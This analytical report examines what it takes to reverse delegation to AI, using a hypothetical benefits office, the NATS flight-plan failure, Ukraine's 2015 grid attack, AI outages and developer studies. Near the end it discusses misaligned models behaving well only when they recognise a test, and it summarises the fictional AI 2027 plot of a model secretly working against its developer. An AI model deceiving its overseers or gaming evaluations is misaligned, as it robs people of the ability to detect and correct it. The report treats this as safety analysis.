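Removing an AI system can also leave tainted records behind. If the benefits office switches off its risk model but leaves old scores in the files, an investigator may see that a family was once "high risk" and treat this as a fact about the family. But deleting the scores would make it harder for a family to appeal against an old decision, because they need to know how the office reached it. Frimpong recommends archiving the system's outputs and decision logs at the start of a withdrawal, then checking the working records for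 contamination. The office could move the scores to an archive open to appeal staff but not to investigators.

Habits and categories can also persist after the AI is removed. Staff may go on sorting claimants into the AI's risk groups, or ask for a second signature only where the AI used to raise an alert. To find these habits and categories, an organisation can compare its written procedures from before, during and after the AI's use. It should also watch people at work, since habits may not be written down.

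The remaining kinds of debris are public distrust, harm that nobody has put right, and uncertainty about who is responsible for doing so. Restoring an investigator's skills would not help a family that lost its home after a false accusation.

One of Frimpong's two examples is an experimental hiring tool that Amazon built between 2014 and 2017. The tool was trained on ten years of mostly male hires and marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon dropped it. Frimpong suggests that the tool could have left lasting habits among recruiters, but acknowledges inferring this from how such tools work. There is no independently verified account of Amazon's hiring afterwards.

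The other case is much better documented. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that helped flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud and treated dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The government resigned in January 2021, and later that year fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The case is strong evidence that harm and distrust can outlast a system, but it provides no evidence that officials kept thinking in the algorithm's categories. Frimpong supports that claim with plausible mechanisms rather than a documented example.

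Frimpong also proposes a checklist for withdrawals, which includes interviewing operators about lost skills, giving people a way to challenge past decisions, and naming an official responsible for the remaining risks. The main objection, which Frimpong raises, is that an organisation that completed the checklist honestly would produce evidence that others could use against it. Frimpong therefore thinks regulators or large customers would have to require the checklist, with some legal protection for people who report problems in good faith.

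### The American rule on unsafe government AI

US federal agencies must already stop using AI in high-stakes functions when it lacks adequate safeguards. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies for the president, issued this rule in April 2025 in memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memo covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose use could have significant effects. If such a system does not perform well enough, the agency must have a plan to discontinue it until it complies. If the agency cannot properly reduce the risks, it must stop using the system.

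The required safeguards include testing before deployment, continued monitoring and human oversight. Federal agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they complied, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. The approach has lasted through a change of president. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both the OMB memo that sets these requirements and its Biden-era predecessor to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

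An agency can avoid the duty if its chief AI officer waives one or more of the requirements, but the agency must make the waiver public, according to a law firm's summary, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*.

There is little public evidence that agencies stopped any systems under this rule in 2026. The best-known federal removal that year, of Claude, followed a dispute over military uses and did not result from the memo. Agencies may have dropped other systems without announcing it.

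Some official decisions in 2026 made removal less likely. In August, the government's personnel office advised that some uses of AI in hiring, including helping to evaluate applicants, probably fall outside the category that requires stricter risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). In October, the Department of Homeland Security allowed its chief AI officer to waive any requirement of its AI directive, even for uses the directive prohibits. Experts criticised the change, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026).

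Staff shortages may make the rule hard to follow. An IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency with too few people to check an AI system's work is unlikely to have enough to do that work by hand. If it removed the system as the memo requires, some of the work would probably have to wait until it hired and trained more staff.

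## What would full withdrawal require?

An organisation that removes AI from one function can move staff there from functions where AI still does much of the work. Full withdrawal rules this out because every department needs more people at the same time.

### One organisation, a sector or a society

The benefits office could stop using AI itself but still depend on it through the firms it buys from. For example, it could send letters to a translation agency that uses AI, hire an outside accountant who does, or run software that another company wrote with AI.

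An office that stopped using AI could also borrow staff from offices that still used it. Suppose 20 such offices each have ten caseworkers and receive 1,000 claims a day, which would take 50 caseworkers to decide by hand. If one office withdrew alone, it could borrow the 40 it lacked by taking two or three from each of the other 19, where AI would cover for them. If all 20 withdrew together, they would need 1,000 caseworkers and have 200. They could decide 4,000 of the 20,000 daily claims, and somebody would have to choose which ones, preferably by the same rule everywhere.

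When a whole society withdraws, the office's suppliers lose their AI too, so the order in which functions return starts to matter. The office cannot pay claims until the banks can process payments, and the banks need electricity and a working network. Several of these services may need the same engineers, so someone needs the authority to decide where to send them first. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual analysis of catastrophic risks, point out that a society may keep its equipment and expertise but be unable to get them where they are needed. They add that backups that look separate can fail together if they rely on the same communications.

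| Who withdraws | Functions people must cover | Where extra help can come from | Who sets the order of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | All of its own | Suppliers, competitors and recruits, including firms that use AI | Its managers |
| A sector | Everything the sector does | Other sectors, though few of their staff know the work | A regulator or industry body |
| A society | Everything, including power, communications and payments | Retired workers, trainees and other countries | The government |

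Withdrawing together is easier in one respect. An organisation that gives up AI alone may lose customers to faster rivals and staff to employers who still allow it. If the whole sector withdraws, customers and staff can't leave for a competitor that still uses AI.

No society has tried full withdrawal. The closest evidence on how much work people can take back at short notice comes from sudden failures of older automation.

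### Air traffic control at less than a tenth of its capacity

On 28 August 2023, the British air traffic company NATS lost the system that processes airlines' flight plans. The system was conventional software, not modern AI. It failed on a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris that contained a three-letter code shared by waypoints in North Dakota and France. The software picked the wrong waypoint and calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it. It then shut down, as designed, to avoid sending controllers bad data. The backup ran the same software on the same plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds.

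Staff then had to enter flight data by hand. They could process about 60 plans an hour, while the system normally processed 700 to 800 at busy times and about 900 at peaks, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). The control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for manual entry. The Prestwick centre also had terminals, but its staff had trained only to make minor edits. NATS had intended manual entry only for correcting the few plans that the software rejected each day, and had provided enough staff and terminals for that.

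Controllers could keep working at first because their own system held flight data for the next four hours. But this data goes out of date as aircraft change speed, height or route, and NATS estimates that people can keep up with the changes for only about two hours before it has to restrict flights. Staff therefore concentrated on updating the data for aircraft already in the air and left most new plans waiting. Eurocontrol, which manages air traffic flow across Europe, issued the first restrictions under an existing procedure two minutes after NATS formally contacted it. The limit began at 360 flights an hour across the UK at 11:00, fell to 60 at 12:20 and reached 30 at 13:00. NATS lifted the last restrictions just after 18:00.

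The failure disrupted the plans of more than 700,000 passengers and others and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million, but nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. The people who entered the data did it well enough, but there were far too few of them. NATS stayed safe by refusing most of the work, which was possible because aircraft can wait on the ground. It could not hold back flights that had already taken off, or those leaving from airports outside Europe and neighbouring regions. A hospital that gave up AI could also postpone routine scans, but not emergencies.

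NATS could have kept a larger reserve. It estimated that about 200 extra staff, working around the clock for the busiest seven months of the year, could provide 80% of the system's capacity for £10.75 million a year. That would break even if the staff prevented the whole loss from one such day every seven to nine years. But NATS argued that so much manual entry would bring more errors and an unacceptable safety risk. Airlines also change their plans more often during a disruption, which means more typing. The reviewers agreed that a reserve on this scale was not justified, and asked NATS to look for smaller improvements.

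Most organisations that did this calculation for their own AI would probably decide not to keep reserve staff, and for any one of them that might be right. But if they all decided this, hardly anyone would have reserve staff if a whole society withdrew its AI at the same time.

NATS also needed outside help to repair the system. Its engineers worked on the fault for more than four hours before they contacted the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, which estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. A specialist on call at home had taken an hour and a half to reach the site, and no single manager was in charge of the incident. Contacting the manufacturer sooner would have helped NATS because the manufacturer had only one emergency that day. If a whole society withdrew AI, a manufacturer's few experts might get calls from hundreds of customers, and might have lost the AI they used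 to search their own code.

### Restoring Ukraine's electricity by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. The remote controls they took over were not modern AI. Crews drove to the substations and manually closed the breakers, the large switches that connect power lines. Power returned within one to six hours, according to OT Security Notes (2026), lecture notes on the security of industrial systems.

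The crews could do this partly because engineers had built the grid so that people could operate it manually. Their skill would have been useless at a substation whose breakers moved only on a computer's command. A society that wants the option of full withdrawal therefore has to buy equipment with manual controls, and keep both the controls and people who can use them.

Normal operation took much longer to restore than the electricity. Power Magazine reported that American investigators who travelled to Ukraine found all the affected distributors still running "under constrained operations" after restoring power. Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack* reports that these constraints lasted for a substantial period. According to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, the attackers had damaged software inside the control equipment,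 so operators had to switch the dispatch centre from automatic to manual mode. The computer systems took months to recover fully, according to the lecture notes, so the distributors probably worked with reduced control for much of that time.

Ukrainian crews restored service so much faster than NATS staff partly because a breaker, once someone closes it, can supply thousands of homes until conditions change. NATS staff had to deal with each flight plan separately, with 800 more arriving in the next hour. Most work that organisations delegate to AI, such as deciding claims, answering customers or writing code, is more like processing flight plans.

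The attack also hit only three distributors. If all of a country's distributors lost their controls at once, crews would have to choose which substations to visit first, perhaps those that supply hospitals and the phone network. They might have to choose with poor information. In 2015 the attackers flooded the distributors' call centres with fake calls, which would have made it harder for customers to report outages.

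### When people lost access to AI

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban in late April. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the ban's effect on programmers who use GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain, more than 36,000 people in total, over four working days before the ban began and four after.

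Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 paper found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' output, although they resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT. They may have been spending more time on its mistakes than it saved them. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the original 2023 version of the study, reported that software releases fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. The 2024 paper replaces that result, which came from a smaller sample and one rare type of event.

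Programmers' output did fall over a longer period. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it ended. They estimate that losing ChatGPT reduced code output by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. In their data, beginners lost the most output, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. The different periods may explain some of this difference, since a beginner can put off a hard problem more easily for four days than for four weeks.

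Losses this small do not show that programmers could manage without AI, because ChatGPT had existed for only four months and other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard, remained available. Many people also got round the ban. Google searches in Italy about virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 percentage points on Google's relative scale on the first working day. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-detect entrances to a network that conceals who is connecting, rose by about 9% that week. To enforce a full withdrawal, a government would need inspectors and network engineers who could find hidden use, including use of models that people run on their own machines.

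Three years later, people still had substitutes when they lost a single model. An American export control directive made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days in June 2026. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, tracked 297 developers who had used it. During the suspension, three-quarters of the code changes they proposed on GitHub listed an older model, Opus 4.8. The share of changes that developers added to their projects within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, which could be due to chance. This measure would miss many drops in quality, because in a sample of these changes, 95% had been approved by the same developer who proposed them. The developers had rolled back to an earlier model, and hardly any had to work by hand.

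Outages sometimes remove the substitutes too. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at overlapping times, which Walker called unusual (*Widespread AI outage underway*, 2026). Grok's developer reported a failure at its Memphis computing centre that had also affected "compute partners" (Xinhua, *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages*, 2026), but nobody has confirmed that the three outages had a common cause. Many businesses use several AI suppliers so that they can switch if one fails. That does little good when several fail together (Ticong, *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, 2026).

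All three services recovered within a few hours, so users could wait. Such interruptions have become more common. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that the network analysis company Ookla counted six days of severe disruption across four major AI apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Even so, Notebookcheck calculated from the companies' figures that ChatGPT had been down for only about eight hours in 90 days and Claude for about 13.

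Some investors also seem to have waited when ChatGPT went down in 2023. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes research by Lin Pengkai and colleagues at Singapore Management University on eight ChatGPT outages during American trading hours. Trading volume fell by roughly 10%, starting about half an hour into an outage. The delay suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to analyse information, not to place orders. The drop was larger for companies that had released news that day. Outages show who relies on AI, but not how well they would adapt to losing it permanently, because an investor can skip a trade during an outage but nobody can keep skipping work indefinitely.

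### Skilled people may refuse to work without AI

In August 2025, METR began an experiment to find out whether newer AI tools had changed the result of an earlier round, which found that AI made experienced developers 19% slower. Developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. By February 2026, METR had concluded that it could no longer measure the effect reliably because too many developers did not want to work without AI (METR, 2026).

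Some developers declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting problems that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged people, but METR thinks the developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more.

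The people and tasks missing from the experiment were probably those AI helped most, so the results likely understate what developers would lose if AI were withdrawn. Ten developers who had also taken part in the earlier round now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more.

These developers had a median of ten years' experience, so most had learned to program long before the tools existed. They could work without the tools but found it slow and unpleasant. A skills test would not detect this, since someone can pass a one-hour test and still resign if they have to work that way every week. An organisation planning to withdraw therefore needs to know how many of its staff would stay, and may have to pay them more or accept less work from them.

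In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days. Participants misjudged how long tasks would take, put some off until the study ended and accepted lower standards, for example by sending emails in imperfect English. Some also found they understood their work better, and two found colleagues more helpful than the AI. One undergraduate said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and did not think she could.

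The study had only ten participants, six of them students, and volunteers could choose a convenient week. But unlike METR's developers, the undergraduate had no older way of working to return to.

### Dependence as an obstacle to stopping

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to switch off an AI system and still find it harder and harder to do so, because it has no other way to keep important services running. Managers are afraid of what happens after the system stops, so knowing how to stop it safely does not solve this problem.

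A simple calculation shows how dependence changes a reasonable person's decision. Suppose a manager sees a warning that the system may cause harm. Stopping makes sense if

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the warning is right, H is the harm if it is, and C is the cost of stopping. If the harm would be £100 million and stopping costs £1 million, the manager should stop for anything above a 1% chance. If the organisation lets its fallback lapse and the cost rises to £20 million, the same manager should wait until the chance exceeds 20%. Nobody has taken away any of the manager's powers, but the organisation will now ignore many warnings that it would once have acted on.

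The Pentagon's exemptions for irreplaceable uses of Claude reflected this kind of dependence. It still completed the removal, which counts against the strongest form of the argument, but it could switch to other AI models. In a full withdrawal there would be no other models to switch to, and C would be much higher.

Sienicki and Sienicki think people can depend on AI and still be able to stop using it. Independent fallback systems, people who have kept their expertise and rehearsed transitions all reduce the cost of stopping. Their analysis is conceptual and does not estimate by how much. NATS's costing of its reserve staff gives a rough idea for a single function.

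The option of full withdrawal is also easier to keep open for now because chatbots are recent. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so anyone who has done a job for more than about four years learned it without a chatbot. Their employers may still have the old forms and manuals.

How long this remains true depends on how quickly those people leave. At the benefits office, which loses a tenth of its caseworkers each year, half of the original group would be gone in six or seven years. A society keeps skilled workers longer than one office does, because people who change employers take their skills with them. If careers last 40 years and workers are spread evenly across them, half of those who learned the job without AI will still be working 20 years later. At most that many could still do the job without AI, since skills can fade from disuse long before retirement.

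A reasonable guess is that most employers could still rely on remembered skill into the early 2030s for work that people did without AI until 2024 or 2025 and that has not grown much since. Remembered skill may stop being enough much sooner where firms have cut the staff who have it, or where AI has raised the volume of work beyond what people ever handled, as with the US military's thousand potential targets a day. The youngest workers, like the Korean undergraduate, already have no such skill to fall back on.

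An organisation can estimate its own date for full withdrawal by counting the people who have done the work without AI in the past year, multiplying by the amount of work each can do in a day, and comparing the result with the amount that cannot wait.

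## Does partial reversal lower the competence bar?

Full withdrawal needs so many people that most organisations would rather reverse only part of their delegation to AI. The argument for partial reversal is that it returns fewer functions to people and leaves the rest to AI, so people need less skill. If this is right, an organisation that could not cope with full withdrawal can still count on a rollback or a selective removal in an emergency.

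Selective removal returns fewer functions to people than full removal does. A rollback may not, because an older model is likely to fail at the hardest tasks in every function, so people need some skill in all of them. AI can keep doing the remaining work only if somebody can tell whether it is doing it properly. The conclusion that partial reversal lowers the competence bar is the weakest part of the argument, because the bar has several measures. An office might need fewer people after a partial reversal than after a full one, but still need each of them to be just as skilled.

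### The benefits office under each option

So far, the benefits office's 1,000 daily claims have all taken about the same time. Suppose instead that 800 are routine and take a caseworker 15 minutes each by hand. The other 200 are high-stakes, such as cases of suspected fraud, and take an expert 90 minutes each. Where AI decides the claims, people check 10% of its routine decisions, taking 6 minutes each, and all its high-stakes decisions, taking 30 minutes each. Each person has six hours a day for this work.

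In a rollback, the office returns to a model that can handle 90% of the routine claims and 40% of the high-stakes ones. People then decide 80 routine and 120 high-stakes claims by hand, and check 72 routine and 80 high-stakes decisions:

(80 × 15) + (120 × 90) + (72 × 6) + (80 × 30) = 14,832 minutes, or about 247 hours

The table gives the same calculation for all four options. Expert hours cover all work on high-stakes claims, whether people decide the claims themselves or check the AI's decisions.

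| Option | Hours deciding by hand | Hours checking AI | Total hours | People | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | 108 | 108 | 18 | 100 |
| Rollback | 200 | 47 | 247 | 42 | 220 |
| AI removed from high-stakes claims only | 300 | 8 | 308 | 52 | 300 |
| Full withdrawal | 500 | 0 | 500 | 84 | 300 |

Removing AI only from high-stakes claims takes 32 fewer people than full withdrawal, but those 32 people would all handle routine claims, which are the easiest to train people for. Both options need 300 hours of expert work a day, which takes 50 experts. An office with only 30 experts can't do either, however many beginners it hires.

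Selective removal doesn't reduce the need for experts here because the office removes AI from every high-stakes claim. If it removed AI from only half of them, experts would decide 100 claims and check the other 100, which would take 200 hours. A narrow enough removal therefore saves expert time, but experts must still be able to decide the hardest claims in the half without AI.

The rollback needs fewer people than selective removal if staff can check each high-stakes decision in 30 minutes. But they may not know the older model's mistakes yet, which could make checking slower. If each check takes about 76 minutes, the rollback needs as many people as selective removal.

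Lost practice could matter more than the choice of option. If disuse makes experts take 50% longer on each claim, selective removal needs 77 people, almost as many as full withdrawal would need with experts in full practice. An office that had planned for 52 would start 25 short, even if its slower experts still got every claim right. Managers can reassign the claims in a day, but as Heydari points out, giving a task back to people does not immediately restore the skill it needs.

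### Can people check work they could not do themselves?

A pause needs only 18 people because checking a high-stakes decision takes a third as long as making one. If experts had to work through the whole claim to check a decision, each check would take 90 minutes and the pause would need 52 people, as many as removing AI from those claims. The number of staff saved by leaving AI in place therefore depends on how much faster experts can check a decision than make one.

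For some tasks, checking the result is far easier than producing it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind sort tasks partly by how hard the result is to verify. Software can check a formal mathematical proof for someone who could never have found it. At the other extreme, open-ended research needs either a highly trusted worker or expensive, labour-intensive oversight.

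Benefit claims contain both kinds of task. Any careful person can confirm that the income on a form matches a payslip, but deciding whether a missing payslip is suspicious takes someone who has seen many claims. Omissions are especially hard to catch because a case summary that leaves out a doctor's letter can read as smoothly as a complete one, so the checker has to expect the letter. If Bainbridge was right that knowing what to expect comes from practice, checkers who never decide claims will gradually stop noticing what is missing.

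The main reply is that checking is a separate skill, a possibility Heydari's framework allows. Senior surgeons who no longer operate can often still judge an operation. But they operated for years first, so their example does not show that someone who had never done the work could judge it.

Experiments on people working with AI give little reason to assume a quick check works. Heydari cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people with AI did substantially better than people alone, but on average worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. If the AI is more accurate than the office's experts, their 100 hours of checking could make decisions worse. Heydari also describes research in which explanations led people to accept more of an AI's recommendations without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones. Interfaces that made people think harder reduced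 this over-reliance but took more effort. To catch errors, an office may need more than 30 minutes for each check.

Checkers also get tired. In management research, a manager's span of control is the number of workers they can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues apply this idea to AI, asking how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They expect the answer to depend on the task. In the benefits office, each expert would check 12 high-stakes decisions a day, and the office could plant errors at different hours to see whether the twelfth check is as good as the first.

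For work that depends on judgement, overseers probably need most of the skill of the people who do it, but the office needs fewer overseers than it would need workers. The office could test whether overseers need manual practice by planting the same errors for experts who still decide claims every week and for colleagues who only check. If both groups caught equally many, it could worry less about keeping its overseers in practice.

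### Learning a half-automated system

After a partial withdrawal, staff have to know what the AI still does, what it has stopped doing, and how their own work should change. The division of work is clearer after a full withdrawal, when everyone knows that people do all of it.

Partial automation does not always make work easier. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that earlier studies disagree about partly automated cars. Some found about the same mental workload as in manual driving, and some found that drivers looked away from the road much more while the automation was on.

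Air France flight 447 shows how dangerous an unfamiliar mix of automated and manual control can be, although its automation was not modern AI. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and less than four and a half minutes later the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

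In an A330, computers move the wing and tail surfaces in response to the pilot's sidestick, following one of several sets of rules called control laws. The BEA, the French accident investigation authority, describes these laws in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

| Control law | What the stick controls | Protection against a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | How sharply the aircraft pitches up or down, and how fast it rolls | The computers prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back |
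| Alternate 2 | Pitch as in normal law, but the roll surfaces directly | A warning sounds, but the aircraft can stall |
| Direct | All these surfaces directly | A warning sounds, but the aircraft can stall |

When the speed readings disagreed, the computers rejected them and switched to a form of alternate 2 law, which left the aircraft partly manual. The co-pilot who was flying had to correct the roll by hand in turbulence, but the computers still held the pitch nearly level, so it needed very little input from him. While he struggled with the roll, he also pulled the nose up strongly. One of the BEA's hypotheses is that he had difficulty combining the two kinds of control.

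The aircraft lost speed as it climbed, and it stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. In most aircraft, a pilot approaching a stall has to keep pulling the stick further back, and can feel that something is wrong. An A330 in alternate law gives no such cue, and can stall without the stick moving if it has too little thrust.

The displays made the mixture harder to understand. They listed what had stopped working but did not show that the computers had rejected the speed readings. A message that protections were lost was only partly true, because one was still active. The flight directors, crossbars that show a pilot where to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times on their own, while the autopilot stayed off unless the crew switched it back on. BEA thinks the crossbars' return made them look more credible and may have influenced the co-pilot's actions.

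Even the stall warning became misleading. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the readings it relied on as invalid. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

Neither co-pilot had received in-flight training in manual handling at high altitude, so better manual flying skills might well have saved the aircraft. But mixed operation also required a skill that full automation and ordinary manual flight did not. A pilot who had learned to fly by hand on a simpler aircraft would still have needed to know how this one behaved in alternate law.

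The crew was also surprised at night, whereas an office can schedule a selective removal and train people first. Other crews had lost their speed readings and stayed close to their flight paths. The Washington Metro's drivers worked alongside a retained automatic protection system for almost 16 years, which suggests that people can get used to a mix of manual and automatic control if it stays the same. The benefits office could make its own mix easier to learn by having people decide every high-stakes claim, every day, and by turning AI functions back on only when a person decides to.

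### When the remaining AI controls the work

AI that stays in one function can determine how much work people have in another. Suppose the benefits office still uses AI to separate routine claims from high-stakes ones. If the AI starts sending experts 50 more claims a day, the office needs 64 people instead of 52.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If the AI wrongly sorts 20 high-stakes claims a day as routine, it will also decide them. Staff check only one routine decision in ten, so on average they would see two of the 20. Managers would believe they had taken AI out of all high-stakes claims while it was still deciding a tenth of them. To prevent this, people have to sort the claims themselves or check a much larger sample of the AI's sorting.

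Linked systems can also act faster than people can correct them. O'Brien and colleagues warn that automated systems can fail rapidly, and that some risks appear only when a model interacts with other systems or organisations after release. Suppose a benefits office has given up AI, but a bank's AI still freezes accounts within seconds of receiving a fraud alert from the office. A caseworker who sends an alert by mistake has no time to withdraw it. If the bank had given up AI too, a clerk might not have read the alert until the afternoon, and the caseworker could have stopped the freeze by phoning at lunchtime. Full withdrawal can therefore let people react more slowly than selective removal does, because the organisations they deal with slow down too.

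The office can often solve this with a delay, such as holding all fraud alerts until the next morning. Delays work for most paperwork because an extra day usually does little harm. They don't work for a power grid or a trading system that has to respond within seconds, so a simpler automatic system has to take over the step.

### When the other models have the same fault

A rollback or a selective removal makes an organisation safer only if the AI it keeps lacks the fault that led to the reversal. Developers often train successive models in similar ways, so a fault may be older than the model where people first notice it. This is why O'Brien and colleagues allow for withdrawing earlier versions too.

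Changing suppliers may not help either. In O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical incident in which attackers use a leaked model to defeat another model's filters, the leaked model might defeat other models' protections too. Officials and companies therefore hold emergency meetings to discuss whether those models also need to be removed or rolled back.

Some faults that the older model shares with the current one are easy to find. If the current model misreads foreign payslips, staff can test the older one on a few hundred and count its mistakes. The hardest fault to rule out is misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned model may behave well whenever it recognises a test, so good results from the older model are weaker evidence that it lacks this fault.

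Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) imagine a rollback for this reason in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the development of superhuman AI. A company called OpenBrain relies on a model, Agent-4, that secretly works against it. In one of the two endings, the company slows down, and its researchers isolate copies of Agent-4 saved at different times and ask them the same questions about their earlier work. The copies cannot coordinate their answers, and their contradictory lies help to expose the deception. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models, such as Agent-3, to continue the work.

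The older models have a milder form of the same fault. Agent-3, which Agent-4 started as a copy of, is also misaligned, but it does not deliberately work against the company. It is honest only about things that its training could verify. OpenBrain's next model, Safer-1, is misaligned too, but it reasons in plain English, so people can usually see what it is planning. It is also less capable than Agent-4, speeding up research 20-fold rather than 70-fold.

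In this story, a partial reversal makes people safer because they can oversee the AI again, even though they have not removed the fault. It also raises the competence bar for oversight. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times as much alignment expertise.

The scenario is fiction, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. It gives a coherent account of how a rollback could help even if the older model shares the fault, but it is not evidence that one would. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, has since supported a much slower path. Under the new plan, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" that would spread development over many years, perhaps a decade. People would then have longer to find a fault before developers pass it on to a stronger model.

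Selective removal has a similar weakness if the same model stays in other functions. If a model misreads payslips, removing it from high-stakes claims prevents its most harmful mistakes. But if the model is misaligned, what it can access may matter more than which claims it decides. A model that handles only routine claims could still do a great deal of damage if it can change payment records.

### Which part of a task should AI keep?

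An organisation can also divide a single function between people and AI. A system may gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry it out. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* uses alarms as an example. An alarm that names a specific critical situation automates more than one that signals only that something is wrong, but less than one that also advises the operator how to respond.

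The best-known evidence on these degrees of automation is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, none of them with modern AI. In those experiments, more automation improved performance while the automation worked and made performance worse when it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), who include three of the meta-analysis's four authors, summarise and defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They call the pattern the lumberjack effect because a taller tree falls harder.

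The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated this ranking with how well people did. A correlation of +1 would mean that performance always rose with automation, and −1 that it always fell. The average was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. Six experiments compared systems that only informed people with systems that also helped choose or carry out the action. Their averages were +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 when it broke down.

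The last figure comes from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure how well people did the task by hand. Most participants across the 18 experiments were students. The automation also failed during the experiment rather than after years of use, so the results probably reflect lost attention more than lost skill. Staff in a planned reversal would at least know beforehand that the AI was being withdrawn.

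*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested for the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator and found no such trade-off. Wickens and colleagues object that part of the plant failed in the simulator, while the computerised procedures that helped the crews kept working. They also think eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect.

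The first objection matters for reversal because removing AI is more like losing the computerised procedures than like having a broken valve. But it shows only that this experiment was a poor test. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the effect holds for experts in complex work.

Two other studies, also of older automation, disagree about which part of a task people should keep. In *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while pilots kept the final decision to release a weapon. The pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than they did under full automation. But Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that people had less work and understood the situation better when the machine chose among the options.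 Their recovery after a failure suffered when they no longer carried out the task themselves.

The evidence moderately supports keeping AI as a source of information while people make the decision and act on it. In the benefits office, AI could collect the documents and list any contradictions, while an expert decides the claim and writes the letter. If this cut the time for a high-stakes claim from 90 minutes to 60, selective removal would need 35 people instead of 52, and 200 expert hours instead of 300. The experts would also get practice from judging every claim, though they should still search the full file themselves in some cases.

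### What each option requires and which dangers remain

Partial reversal can require the same people for two jobs. If an office removes AI from high-stakes claims, its experts must decide those claims, but they are also the best people to investigate when the remaining AI seems to go wrong. Full withdrawal requires the most manual work, but once it is complete, nobody has to supervise AI.

| Option | Manual competence | Oversight competence | Shutdown competence | Dangers left in place |
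|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Low at first: a few experts must establish correct answers for tests and checks | High: AI still does all its present work | High: staff must be able to stop any running system if a fault appears | Faults in the AI already in use; skills that keep fading; new uses of old tools |
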